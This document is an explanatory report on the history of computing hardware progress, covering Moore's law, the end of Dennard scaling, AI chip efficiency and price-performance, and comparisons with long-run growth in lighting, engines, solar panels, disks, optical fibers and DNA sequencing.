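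Rieger suggests that the years of close Dennard scaling may have been an anomaly. By his calculation, performance per watt per dollar improved 7- to 10-fold every two years in the late 1990s, but only 2.9-fold before the early 1990s. Nordhaus also found unusually fast growth late in the century. But the fastest decade he found began in 1985, when the standard voltage was still 5 volts, so Dennard scaling cannot explain all of that growth.

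Horowitz, Alon and colleagues wrote in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that for 30 years chip designers could count on better transistors to rescue a project, even though the industry had never followed Dennard's rules completely.

### Why the pace held

The first transistors on chips were far larger than physics required. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1971) that the smallest workable MOSFET would have a channel a tenth as long as the shortest then in production. They envisioned chips with 10 million to 100 million transistors per square centimeter. By 2019 the densest chips had reached about 10 billion, after engineers had changed the transistor's materials and shape in ways that the 1971 calculation could not have included.

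Engineers could keep improving chips because transistors had room to shrink, and they did so at a regular pace partly because companies coordinated their schedules. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, light-sensitive coatings, masks and design software, all from different companies and all at about the same time. An agreed date makes it less likely that a toolmaker will be two years early and have no customers, or two years late and hold up everyone else.

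Bohr (2007) wrote in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that Dennard's rules became a roadmap for the industry. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers also published formal roadmaps listing what each generation would require and when. In a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum said that Moore's law had been both a prediction and an influence on what companies expected of themselves.

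Sharing a target does not make it achievable, though. After 2005, the industry repeatedly postponed its roadmap's targets for transistor gate length, first by three years and then by five. The schedule had also changed in earlier decades. Bohr noted that new generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and every two years later.

Moore's law also depended on money. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, which amounts to a thousandfold increase over 40 years. This pattern is known as Rock's law or Moore's second law. Manufacturers could afford it because each factory made so many more transistors than the last, and because buyers kept finding uses for them. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mark Horowitz gave the example of cars. Carmakers moved functions such as engine control and braking into electronics because it was cheaper or better than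 the mechanical alternative, and because electronics let them add features every year at the same price. Chip sales from new uses like these helped pay for the next factory, which made transistors cheaper again. Falling costs and rising output have reinforced each other in many other industries too, a relationship known as the experience curve.

Better chips also had to result in better computers, and people had to buy them. Exponential growth in computing therefore depended on growth at three levels:

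- **The chip.** A computer's output is the number of steps it performs, and a chip consists largely of copies of a few simple parts. Doubling the parts can therefore double the output. A car has no comparable set of identical parts that engineers could double to make it go twice as far on a gallon of fuel.
- **The whole computer.** A fast processor achieves little if it spends its time waiting for data. Engineers had to improve memory, connections, cooling and software at a similar pace. For example, they added caches, small fast memories close to the processor, because the main memory could not keep up.
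- **The market.** If each user of a new product persuades others to try it, the number of users follows an S-curve. Companies avoided the slowdown by moving to new products and new groups of customers before the old market was full.

This account is useful because it explains how growth could have failed even while transistors kept shrinking. It is less useful for predicting the growth rate, because it does not imply that the number of transistors should double every two years instead of every four. It also does not guarantee that a new market will appear when an old one fills.

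### The growing research effort

Chip companies had to keep increasing their research to sustain the steady pace of Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

An earlier version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), describes how they measured this. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate the semiconductor share of spending at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with university degrees to get an "effective" number of researchers, which is how many the companies could have hired if they had spent the whole budget on salaries. Dividing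 by income removes the effect of rising pay while still counting spending on laboratories and equipment.

From 1971 to 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, doubling about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate over the same period. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth in transistor counts divided by the effective number of researchers, so by this measure productivity fell 18-fold. The research workforce of 1971, working at 2014 productivity, would have needed 36 years to double the number of transistors on a chip.

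The figure depends on which research is counted. The paper's alternative measures for the whole industry gave increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone the increase was 347-fold, mostly because Intel started so small, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, objected to Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 with only 18 times as many researchers. The same data can show ideas getting much harder or much easier to find, depending on the definition. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a similar doubt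 about using exponential growth as the default standard, given how much denser chips had already become.

This is a good objection to the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues conceded that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. The objection does not weaken their evidence on that narrower question, which is the one relevant to Moore's law. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, added that standard growth models predict steady percentage growth from a constant number of researchers, because their tools improve along with the rest of the economy. In the chip industry the tools improved enormously, and companies still needed many more researchers.

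Another possible problem is that chip companies were also working on power consumption, reliability and new designs, not just on fitting in more transistors. Clancy calculated that this could explain the whole 18-fold increase in research effort only if the share of research devoted to density had fallen from 100% to about 5%. He found so large a shift implausible, but a smaller one would mean that the true increase was less than 18-fold.

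Nintil criticized the choice of companies, since Intel dominated the spending and some of the others had little to do with the most advanced processors. He repeated the calculation using only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chip equipment, which work on producing processors rather than designing them. Their effective research effort still rose eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Some of that increase reflects TSMC's growing share of the industry, but no reasonable selection of companies has shown constant effort.

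These results also count against Kurzweil's model of accelerating growth, since far more spending on research did not make the number of transistors grow any faster.

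## Parallel and specialised chips, 2005 to 2026

After 2005, chip makers kept fitting more and smaller transistors onto each chip, but this no longer made the same program run much faster. Clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation of processors since the mid-1980s. In 2006 they leveled off at around 4 GHz, or 4 billion steps a second, according to lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. Most growth in computing power since then has come from chips that do many calculations at once, which suits neural networks far better than most other software.

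### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the channel anyway. The leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage *V*ₜ:

leakage ∝ e^(−*qV*ₜ/*kT*)

Here *q* is the charge of an electron, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature *kT*/*q* is about 26 millivolts, so in an ideal transistor each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold voltage multiplies the leakage by ten. Lowering the threshold from 300 to 180 millivolts multiplies it by a hundred.

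Dennard scaling required engineers to reduce every voltage in step with the transistor's size, but the thermal voltage, *kT*/*q*, does not shrink with the transistor. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard noted this problem in 1974. It mattered little while threshold voltages were high and leakage was negligible. By the early 2000s, leakage made up a significant part of a chip's power use, and the threshold could go no lower. Reducing only the supply voltage would have made transistors slower, since their speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Designers began to choose both voltages to minimize total power, which is lowest when leakage power is about 30% of switching power.

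Shape of Code notes that current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers dealt with this in 2007 by switching to insulators such as hafnium oxide, which work in a thicker layer. The new insulators did not reduce leakage through the channel, so the voltage stayed near 1 volt.

### Many slow processors instead of one fast one

A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, and because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, it uses less energy for each operation. Bill Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, gave figures for an experimental chip in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). The chip runs at up to 1,760 million steps a second at 1.05 volts, and at 152 million at 0.46 volts. By the square rule, each operation at the lower voltage takes about a fifth of the energy,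 but about 12 chips running at that voltage would be needed to match the speed of one at the higher voltage.

Parallel computing therefore uses more transistors to save energy, and transistors were still getting cheaper under Moore's law. In the mid-2000s processor makers began putting two cores, each a complete processor, on one chip, then four and more. But a second core helps only if the software can give it work. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in sequence, adding cores can make the program at most ten times as fast.

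Computer graphics has no such difficulty, because a chip can work out the color of each pixel separately. Graphics processing units (GPUs) already had many small processing units for this reason. In 2006 Nvidia replaced the separate units for different drawing steps with one uniform set of cores that could also run scientific programs, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

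### Koomey's energy trend

Energy limited computers long before 2005, and the record of computations per unit of electricity goes back to ENIAC. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) calculates this efficiency by dividing each machine's speed, mostly taken from Nordhaus, by its measured power at full load. The table compares the paper's doubling times with later estimates.

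| Computers | Period | Doubling time of computations per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum-tube computers | 1946–1958 | 1.35 years |
| All types | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years |
| Personal computers | 1975–2009 | 1.52 years |
| Processors at full load | After 2000 | About 2.6 years |
| Servers at full load | 2009–2016 | 2.9 years |

Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip company AMD reported the slowdown after 2000 in a later article in Electronic Design. The 2011 study had fitted a single trend line to 63 years of data, which hid the slowdown in the last nine. Efficiency growth fell from about 100-fold per decade to about 16-fold. Engineers partly made up for this in laptops by cutting idle power use, but that saves little on AI chips that run near full load for weeks.

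GPUs seem to have avoided the slowdown. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance per watt of Nvidia's best data-center GPU doubled every 1.57 years from 2007 to 2025, the same as Koomey's old rate. However, they used theoretical peak speeds. They also had to use 32-bit speeds for chips before 2016, so part of the gain comes from switching to less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI used only 32-bit arithmetic and found a doubling time of 3 years for AI chips between 2010 and 2023.

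The energy record also bears on Sejnowski's claim. In *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, a 2009 draft of their study, Koomey, Berard and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other technology that had improved as rapidly for as long as information technology. However, they did not compare it with any other technology, and the sentence does not appear in the published version.

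### Why neural networks suit these chips

In each layer of a neural network, every artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers called weights and adds up the results. If the inputs are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the output of neuron *i* before any further processing is

*y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + …

The neurons in the layer don't depend on each other's outputs, so a chip can compute them all at once. If the network processes many examples together, computing the whole layer means multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers).

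Matrix multiplication also reuses its data heavily. Multiplying two 4,000-by-4,000 grids takes 64 billion multiplications but uses only 32 million input numbers, so each number takes part in 4,000 multiplications. This reuse can save energy, because moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1.

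A GPU also uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its data, 20 times the energy of the single multiplication and addition that the instruction might perform. In 2017 Nvidia spread this overhead over more arithmetic by introducing the tensor core, a unit that multiplies whole small matrices. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, doing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one clock cycle. One instruction could then perform 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for neural networks from the start, and AMD and Intel added matrix units to their GPUs in 2020 and 2022.

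Neural networks also tolerate rounding. Dally explained in a talk reported by StatNano (2023) that the energy needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits saves about three-quarters of the energy. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for its size and 23 for its digits. Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps the eight bits for size but drops most of the bits for digits. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do parts of a language model's work with 8-bit numbers, and its successors can use 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Designers can make such coarse numbers usable by giving each small group a shared scale factor.

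### A thousandfold gain, taken apart

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations a second. The H100 can do about 4,000 trillion, a thousand times as many. Dally divided this gain into four factors: 16 from shorter numbers, 12.5 from instructions that do more work, 2.5 from better manufacturing and 2 from skipping zeros. The last factor relies on setting at least two in every group of four weights in a trained network to zero, so that the chip can skip half the multiplications.

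By this account Moore's law contributed very little. But Dally gave no factor for larger chips or higher power, and his four factors already multiply to 1,000. Epoch AI's list of the H100's speeds in different modes allows another breakdown. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the H100 does about 66 trillion operations a second, 17 times as many as the K20X. Using its matrix units, it does 495 trillion with a 19-bit format, 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Skipping zeros doubles the 8-bit speed again.

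| Source of the gain | Dally's factor | Factor from rated speeds |
|---|---|---|
| More and better transistors, larger chips, more power | 2.5 (manufacturing only) | 17 |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 4 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| All combined | 1,000 | About 1,000 |

Dally's factor for shorter numbers matches the energy rule, since multiplying numbers a quarter as long takes a sixteenth of the energy. The same change raises the rated speed, which is what a buyer gets, only fourfold, or somewhat more if part of the gain from the 19-bit format is counted in that row. On a logarithmic scale, conventional improvements account for about two-fifths of the total gain in the right-hand column and an eighth in Dally's. The right-hand column is the better guide to what Moore's law contributed, although it doesn't distinguish extra transistors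 from extra area and power. A 17-fold gain in ten years means a doubling about every two and a half years, slightly slower than Moore's law.

Some of the gain in performance per GPU comes from size. Nvidia's largest chips had reached the maximum area that a printing machine can expose at once, so for its next generation, in 2024, Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon, called dies, into one GPU. This can double the performance per GPU, but it takes twice the silicon.

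### Which gains can happen again

Engineers can't shorten numbers much further, because halving the length of a 4-bit number twice leaves a single bit. They may still find better ways to use the bits they have. Dally showed that spacing 4-bit values logarithmically cuts the worst rounding error to 9%, from 33% for 4-bit whole numbers.

Matrix units have also already delivered their large gain. On recent chips, the 8-bit version uses about 30 picojoules for overhead and 160 for arithmetic, so removing all the overhead would save at most 16% of the energy. Dally expects further gains from skipping more zeros, but some networks lose accuracy when half their weights are removed.

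Nvidia has given less chip space to the 64-bit units that many scientific programs use, which is another change it cannot repeat. Its 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022, and AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at such work. Designers can still add more transistors and more dies. But extra dies mostly raise a GPU's price and power use along with its speed, so only better transistors can repeatedly improve efficiency.

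The measured pace of progress depends on how analysts treat these one-time gains. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, compares 16-bit operations in 2016 with 4-bit operations in 2024 and gives growth of 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62% a year when they compared 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs at 16 bits and counted the switch to matrix units as progress. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports Epoch AI's figure of 36%, which leaves out the extra gains from matrix units and new formats. If those gains run out, 36% is the best guide to future growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the recent pace will last.

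### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI has two estimates of annual growth in the price-performance of AI chips, 37% and 49%. The lower rate appears to come from a series of leading GPUs at their release. Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and adjusts for inflation with an index of producer prices in the data industry.

Epoch AI fitted the 49% rate to actual purchases from 2023 to 2025. That series excludes the cost of the server and adjusts for consumer price inflation. Its average can rise even when no chip improves, because buyers can switch to better-value chips that already exist. The two estimates do not really conflict, since 37% lies within the higher one's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over ten years, though, price-performance would grow 23-fold at 37% a year and 54-fold at 49%.

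Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that this is 37 times the performance per dollar. Over those nine years, performance grew by about 80% a year and the price by 21%, so performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, the same as Epoch AI's rate for 2023–2025.

The 200-fold figure still includes some benefit from shorter numbers. Epoch AI's correction for precision removes that benefit only if halving the length of a number doubles the speed, and the GB300's GPU runs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones. At 16 bits, that GPU is about 120 times as fast as the P100, according to figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, so performance per dollar rose about 22-fold, or 41% a year. They found the same annual growth across Nvidia's data-center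 GPUs since 2007, without adjusting for inflation. They could not find prices for about a third of the chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices.

### Memory falls behind

All these figures measure arithmetic speed, but a chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies numbers. Since 2016 Nvidia's data-center GPUs have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor, but their memory bandwidth grew by only 23% a year from 2007 to 2025, while their 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 62% a year. At those rates, the amount of arithmetic a chip can do for each byte it moves to or from memory grows about 17-fold in a decade.

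The H100, for example, can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers from memory in that time, so it must use each number about 590 times to stay busy. Large matrix multiplications easily achieve this reuse. But a language model writing text for one user uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per word or word fragment, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests together. In training, AI chips reach between 20% and 70% of their peak speed, according to Epoch AI's 2023 survey.

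Memory has also improved much less per dollar than arithmetic. 16-bit arithmetic performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, while memory capacity per dollar grew by 9% and bandwidth per dollar by about 8%, a doubling time of nine years. For work that depends on bandwidth, the price-performance of AI chips has therefore grown far more slowly than either of Epoch AI's headline rates. A shortage of memory chips that began by late 2025 has raised their prices. HBM and the packaging that joins it to the processor also limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

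### Whether Moore's law has ended

People who think Moore's law is over can point to Dally's factor for manufacturing. Ten years of new processes improved performance 2.5-fold, whereas Dennard scaling had offered 2.7 times as much switching in a single generation. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* contrasts the company's recent progress, which takes new design ideas for each processor, with an earlier time when engineers could rely on ever smaller and faster chips. Prices have also risen. The release prices of Nvidia's data-center GPUs rose by about 15% a year from 2007 to 2025, and those of its best GPUs by 23%.

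The 32-bit speed of AI chips has doubled every 2.3 years for nearly two decades. Rahman credits the similar trend in 16-bit speed to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and specialised design. Matrix units and large on-chip memories are useful only because manufacturers can still fit more transistors onto a chip.

Both sides are partly right, because transistor counts have kept rising but each generation no longer brings the large gains in speed and energy efficiency that Dennard scaling did. Moore's original law also concerned the cost of each transistor, for which there is little public evidence. Chip makers keep their prices for processed wafers and their defect rates confidential. Nvidia's prices are a poor substitute because they include memory, packaging and a large profit margin. Growth in price-performance doesn't show that transistors are still getting cheaper either,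 because specialised designs can get more arithmetic out of each one.

### How much physical room remains

The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that electronic computers could in theory become 100 billion times as energy-efficient as they were then. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had improved about 40,000-fold by the time of their study, which left room for a further 2.5 million-fold improvement. If efficiency has doubled every 2.6 years since 2009, it has improved about another 90-fold, and roughly a 27,000-fold improvement remains. That would take about 15 more doublings, or about 38 years at the same rate. If efficiency has instead doubled every 1.57 years, roughly a 1,400-fold improvement remains, which would take about ten more doublings, or about 16 years.

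Whatever the transistor design, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit set by thermodynamics. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports that the H100 does up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 250 million times the limit. The possible improvement is far smaller than that ratio, because one operation involves many bits and a transistor needs much more than the minimum energy to switch reliably.

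Engineers will probably meet other obstacles long before either limit. An insulating layer a few atoms thick cannot be made ten times thinner, and the 26 millivolts that stopped voltage scaling are fixed at room temperature. Estimates of such barriers have been too pessimistic before, as Hoeneisen and Mead's was in 1971, but further gains in energy efficiency will need changes to the transistor at least as large as those that proved their estimate wrong.

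## Other technologies with long exponential growth, 1800 to 2026

Computing power per dollar has grown by roughly 50% a year since the mid-1940s, or about 58-fold every decade. Several other technologies have records long enough for comparison. Where the record is a falling price, the growth rates below are for how much a fixed sum buys. For example, if a price falls by 12% a year, a dollar buys about 14% more each year, because 1/0.88 is about 1.14.

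### Two centuries of cheaper light

In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) calculated the cost of artificial light in Britain over the 300 years from the early eighteenth century. They combined the price of each fuel with the amount of light that lamps of the time could get from it, then averaged the results for candles, gas, kerosene and electricity, weighted by spending on each. They give the cost per million lumen-hours. A 100-watt filament bulb gives about 1,600 lumens, according to Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026), so it would take about 26 days to produce that much light.

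| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (in pounds of 2000) | Annual growth in light per pound since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.2% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 4.8% |
| 1950 | £18 | 5.4% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 4.0% |

Light became 3,200 times cheaper between 1800 and 2000, an average improvement of 4.1% a year, or a doubling every 17 years. The pace varied less than computing's did from decade to decade, though averaging over 50 years hides some of the variation.

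A succession of devices kept the growth going, as in computing. Gas lamps used half as much energy as tallow candles for the same light, and they took over between the 1810s and about 1850. Electric bulbs arrived in the 1880s but did not become cheaper to run than gas until the 1920s, because gas companies responded with a much more efficient lamp of their own. The filament bulb then hardly improved between the 1930s and the 1990s. The price of light still fell by a factor of seven between 1950 and 2000, so cheaper electricity must account for much of that fall.

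Fouquet and Pearson left out the cost of the lamps because they could not find enough data. The usual price series for AI chips have the opposite gap, since they include the cost of the equipment but not the electricity.

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, tracked the price of light back to Babylonian times. He found that a conventional price index for lighting had overstated the growth in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800. That error amounts to nearly 4% a year, about the rate at which light was becoming cheaper in Britain.

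An earlier starting date makes the growth look much slower. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* starts in 1300, which gives average growth of 1.3% a year up to 2000. Light became 3,200 times cheaper after 1800, so it became less than four times cheaper in the five centuries before that.

Light can still become cheaper, but lamp efficiency is approaching its limit. A 60-watt filament bulb gives about 12 lumens per watt and an ordinary LED bulb about 100. The theoretical maximum for white light is around 300, roughly three times the efficiency of the LED bulb.

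### Engines, power stations and top speed

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of the energy in its coal into useful work, while the best gas-fired power stations of the 2020s convert about 64% of the energy in their fuel into electricity. Efficiency therefore rose about 130-fold in three centuries, or 1.6% a year. It cannot double again, because it cannot exceed 100%.

Engines grew in size much faster than in efficiency. The output of the largest steam-turbine generator grew 10% a year for 74 years, from about 1 megawatt in 1899 to 1,300 megawatts in 1973. Fifty years later, the largest produced only about a third more.

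Electricity generation grew at a similar rate. The United States generated about 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 25 billion in 1912, growing 15% a year. Growth then averaged 7–8% a year until 1970, when output reached 1.6 trillion kilowatt-hours. It has averaged less than 2% a year since, and output was about 4.4 trillion in 2025.

Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, found that light, heating, mechanical power and transport all became cheaper in Britain over the centuries. But according to their later paper, light became about 30 times cheaper in the nineteenth century, while the cost of passenger transport fell by only two thirds and the cost of heating by 40%.

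The top speed of travel is the clearest case of growth that stopped. George and Robert Stephenson's locomotive *Rocket* reached about 48 kilometers an hour in 1829, and an experimental electric train reached 210 in 1903. The crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,900 on their return from the Moon in 1969. The record rose 830-fold from 1829 to 1969, or 4.9% a year, and after 1903 it doubled about every nine years.

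Nobody has traveled much faster than the crew of Apollo 10 did in 1969, because any spacecraft returning from the Moon arrives at about the same speed. If the top speed had kept growing as it did from 1903 to 1969, it would have reached almost 4 million kilometers an hour by 2026. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but airliners now fly no faster than the jets of the early 1960s.

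### Solar panels

Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. One estimate puts the 1956 price at about $1,900 per watt of capacity in 2019 dollars, but regular records start in the 1970s. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives $106 a watt for 1976 and 38 cents for 2019. Capacity per dollar therefore grew by about 15% a year from 1956 to 1976 and 14% a year from 1976 to 2019.

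A longer series, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), gives a similar rate. It combines three sources to cover 1975 to 2024, excludes installation, and from 2010 uses prices for panels sold in Europe. The blog post *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026) uses this series to put the 2024 price at 0.2% of the 1975 price. That is a 500-fold improvement, or about 14% a year.

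Solar panel prices fell sharply between 2022 and 2025 and then held roughly steady into early 2026, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. Chinese manufacturers undercut one another during the years of falling prices, and their trade association has since announced plans to cut production. A price war can lower prices without improving the technology, so technical progress was probably slower than the fall in prices before 2025 would suggest.

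Solar electricity cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as the year before, according to Dardour and Zamora's (2026) report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The cost of building a solar plant fell again, to $667 per kilowatt, but the electricity did not get cheaper because financing became more expensive and new plants produced a slightly smaller share of their maximum output. The cost of the electricity has fallen by 89% since 2010, and IRENA expects slower declines until 2035, as TaiyangNews' *IRENA* reports.

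### Why prices and quantities cannot be mixed

Solar power appears to have grown about as fast as computing when measured by installed capacity. The world's solar capacity rose from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 2,392 gigawatts at the end of 2025, an 8-million-fold increase. The average growth rate over those 49 years was 38% a year, close to the 41% annual growth in performance per dollar of Nvidia's data-center GPUs since 2007.

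Installed solar capacity depends partly on spending, so it is fairer to compare it with the total computing power in use. In 2025 the world's solar capacity grew by 27%, while its stock of AI computing power tripled. By price, solar improved by 14% a year and computing by about 50%. Computing is ahead on both measures, and solar looks competitive only when growth in its capacity is compared with improvement in the price of computing.

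Light shows the same gap. Its price in Britain fell 3,200-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total consumption rose about 40,000-fold, partly because the population grew and became richer. Quantities can also be harder to reconstruct than prices. In *Seven centuries of energy services*, Fouquet and Pearson had estimated about the same fall in price but a 25,000-fold increase in consumption.

### Magnetic disks

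IBM's first disk drive, introduced in 1956, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch of disk. Drives on sale in 2025 store 1.5 trillion to 2 trillion. Density has risen nearly a billionfold in 69 years, or about 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

No other technology here comes as close to computing in both speed and duration. Even so, over 69 years, growth of 50% a year produces more than a thousand times as much improvement as growth of 35%.

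Most of the gain in density came before 2011, when the best drives stored about 600 billion bits per square inch. Over the 55 years to 2011, density grew by an average of 43% a year, slightly faster than doubling every two years (41% a year). Since then it has grown by only about 10% a year.

### Optical fibers

An optical fiber is a strand of glass that carries data as light. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (Richardson, Fini and Nelson, 2013) plots the best laboratory results from a leading annual conference and shows that the capacity of a single fiber rose tenfold every four years, or 78% a year.

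They describe this growth as lasting 40 years, which cannot be right. Forty years at that rate would multiply capacity ten billion times, so a fiber carrying 100 trillion bits a second in 2013 would have carried only 10,000 in 1973, too few for one digital telephone call. Communications of the ACM gives a more plausible increase of 10 million-fold between the 1970s and the mid-2010s, or about 50% a year.

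Engineers achieved this first by making the glass clearer and switching the light on and off faster. In the 1990s they began sending many colors of light through the same fiber, with amplifiers that could strengthen all of them at once. From about 2010 they packed several bits into each pulse by varying the timing and strength of the light wave.

All these methods are nearly exhausted in ordinary fiber, which can carry at most about 100 trillion bits a second. The amplifiers work over a band of frequencies about 10 trillion hertz wide, and each hertz can carry about 10 bits a second. Each further bit per hertz would require roughly doubling the strength of the signal relative to the noise. But beyond a certain strength, the light changes the properties of the glass, and the resulting distortion cancels the benefit.

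Recent records come from a different kind of fiber. *Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) reports an estimated capacity of 25,240 trillion bits a second in a strand with 19 separate cores. It cites results of 22,900 trillion from 2023 and 2,050 trillion from 2015. The 2015 and 2025 results imply growth of about 29% a year, but a strand with 19 cores is similar to 19 separate fibers. Few companies want to install such strands. A director of the equipment maker Infinera told Communications of the ACM that operators treat laying new fiber as a last resort.

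Laboratory progress can also be slow to reach undersea cables. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* found that the capacity of transatlantic cables grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suggests companies had built too much during the dot-com boom.

### DNA sequencing

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical units in its DNA. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion of these units. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has published the cost of sequencing a human genome at the laboratories it funds. Its figures include labor, chemicals, overheads and machines, but not the later work of assembling and interpreting the sequence. The cost fell from $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in May 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The number of genomes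 that could be sequenced per dollar therefore grew 190,000-fold in less than 21 years, or 80% a year.

That average combines three very different periods. Until 2007 the laboratories used refined versions of the method used to sequence the first human genome. In January 2008 they switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once.

| Period | Cost per genome | Annual growth in genomes per dollar |
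|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to 2006 | $95 million to $14 million | Nearly 50% |
| January 2008 to late 2015 | $3 million to $1,500 | About 165% |
| Late 2015 to May 2022 | $1,500 to $500 | About 18% |

Sequencing has improved more slowly than AI chips since 2015, although newer price announcements can make its progress look faster. Ultima Genomics (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced a "$60 genome" in October 2026. This is an advertised price, while the official figures are a laboratory's full costs, so adding it to the official series would misleadingly suggest that growth had recovered to more than 60% a year. Ultima Genomics (2025) had advertised an $80 genome 20 months earlier. The company's two prices imply growth of about 19% a year, almost the same as the official rate after 2015.

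The starting figure is just as uncertain. NHGRI estimates that the first human genome, finished in 2003, cost between $500 million and $1 billion, but that a second one that year would have cost about $50 million. Using the first genome's cost as the starting figure makes the total improvement 10 to 20 times larger than using the second's.

### The growth rates side by side

The table gives each technology's longest period of rapid growth and what has happened since. The figures for engines, electricity, disks and travel come from rounded values for well-known machines and years.

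| Technology | Kind of measure | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time | Total gain | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, calculations per dollar | Price | 1945–2006 | 57% | 1.5 years | About 800 billion | 41% a year for Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 |
| Light per pound, UK | Price | 1800–2000 | 4.1% | 17 years | 3,200 | Improving with LEDs |
| Engine efficiency | Performance | 1712–2025 | 1.6% | 45 years | 130 | Near its limit |
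| Largest turbine generator | Performance | 1899–1973 | 10% | 7 years | 1,300 | Almost stopped |
| Electricity generation, US | Quantity | 1902–1970 | 8.6% | 8 years | 270 | Under 2% a year |
| Top speed of travel | Performance | 1829–1969 | 4.9% | 14 years | 830 | Stopped |
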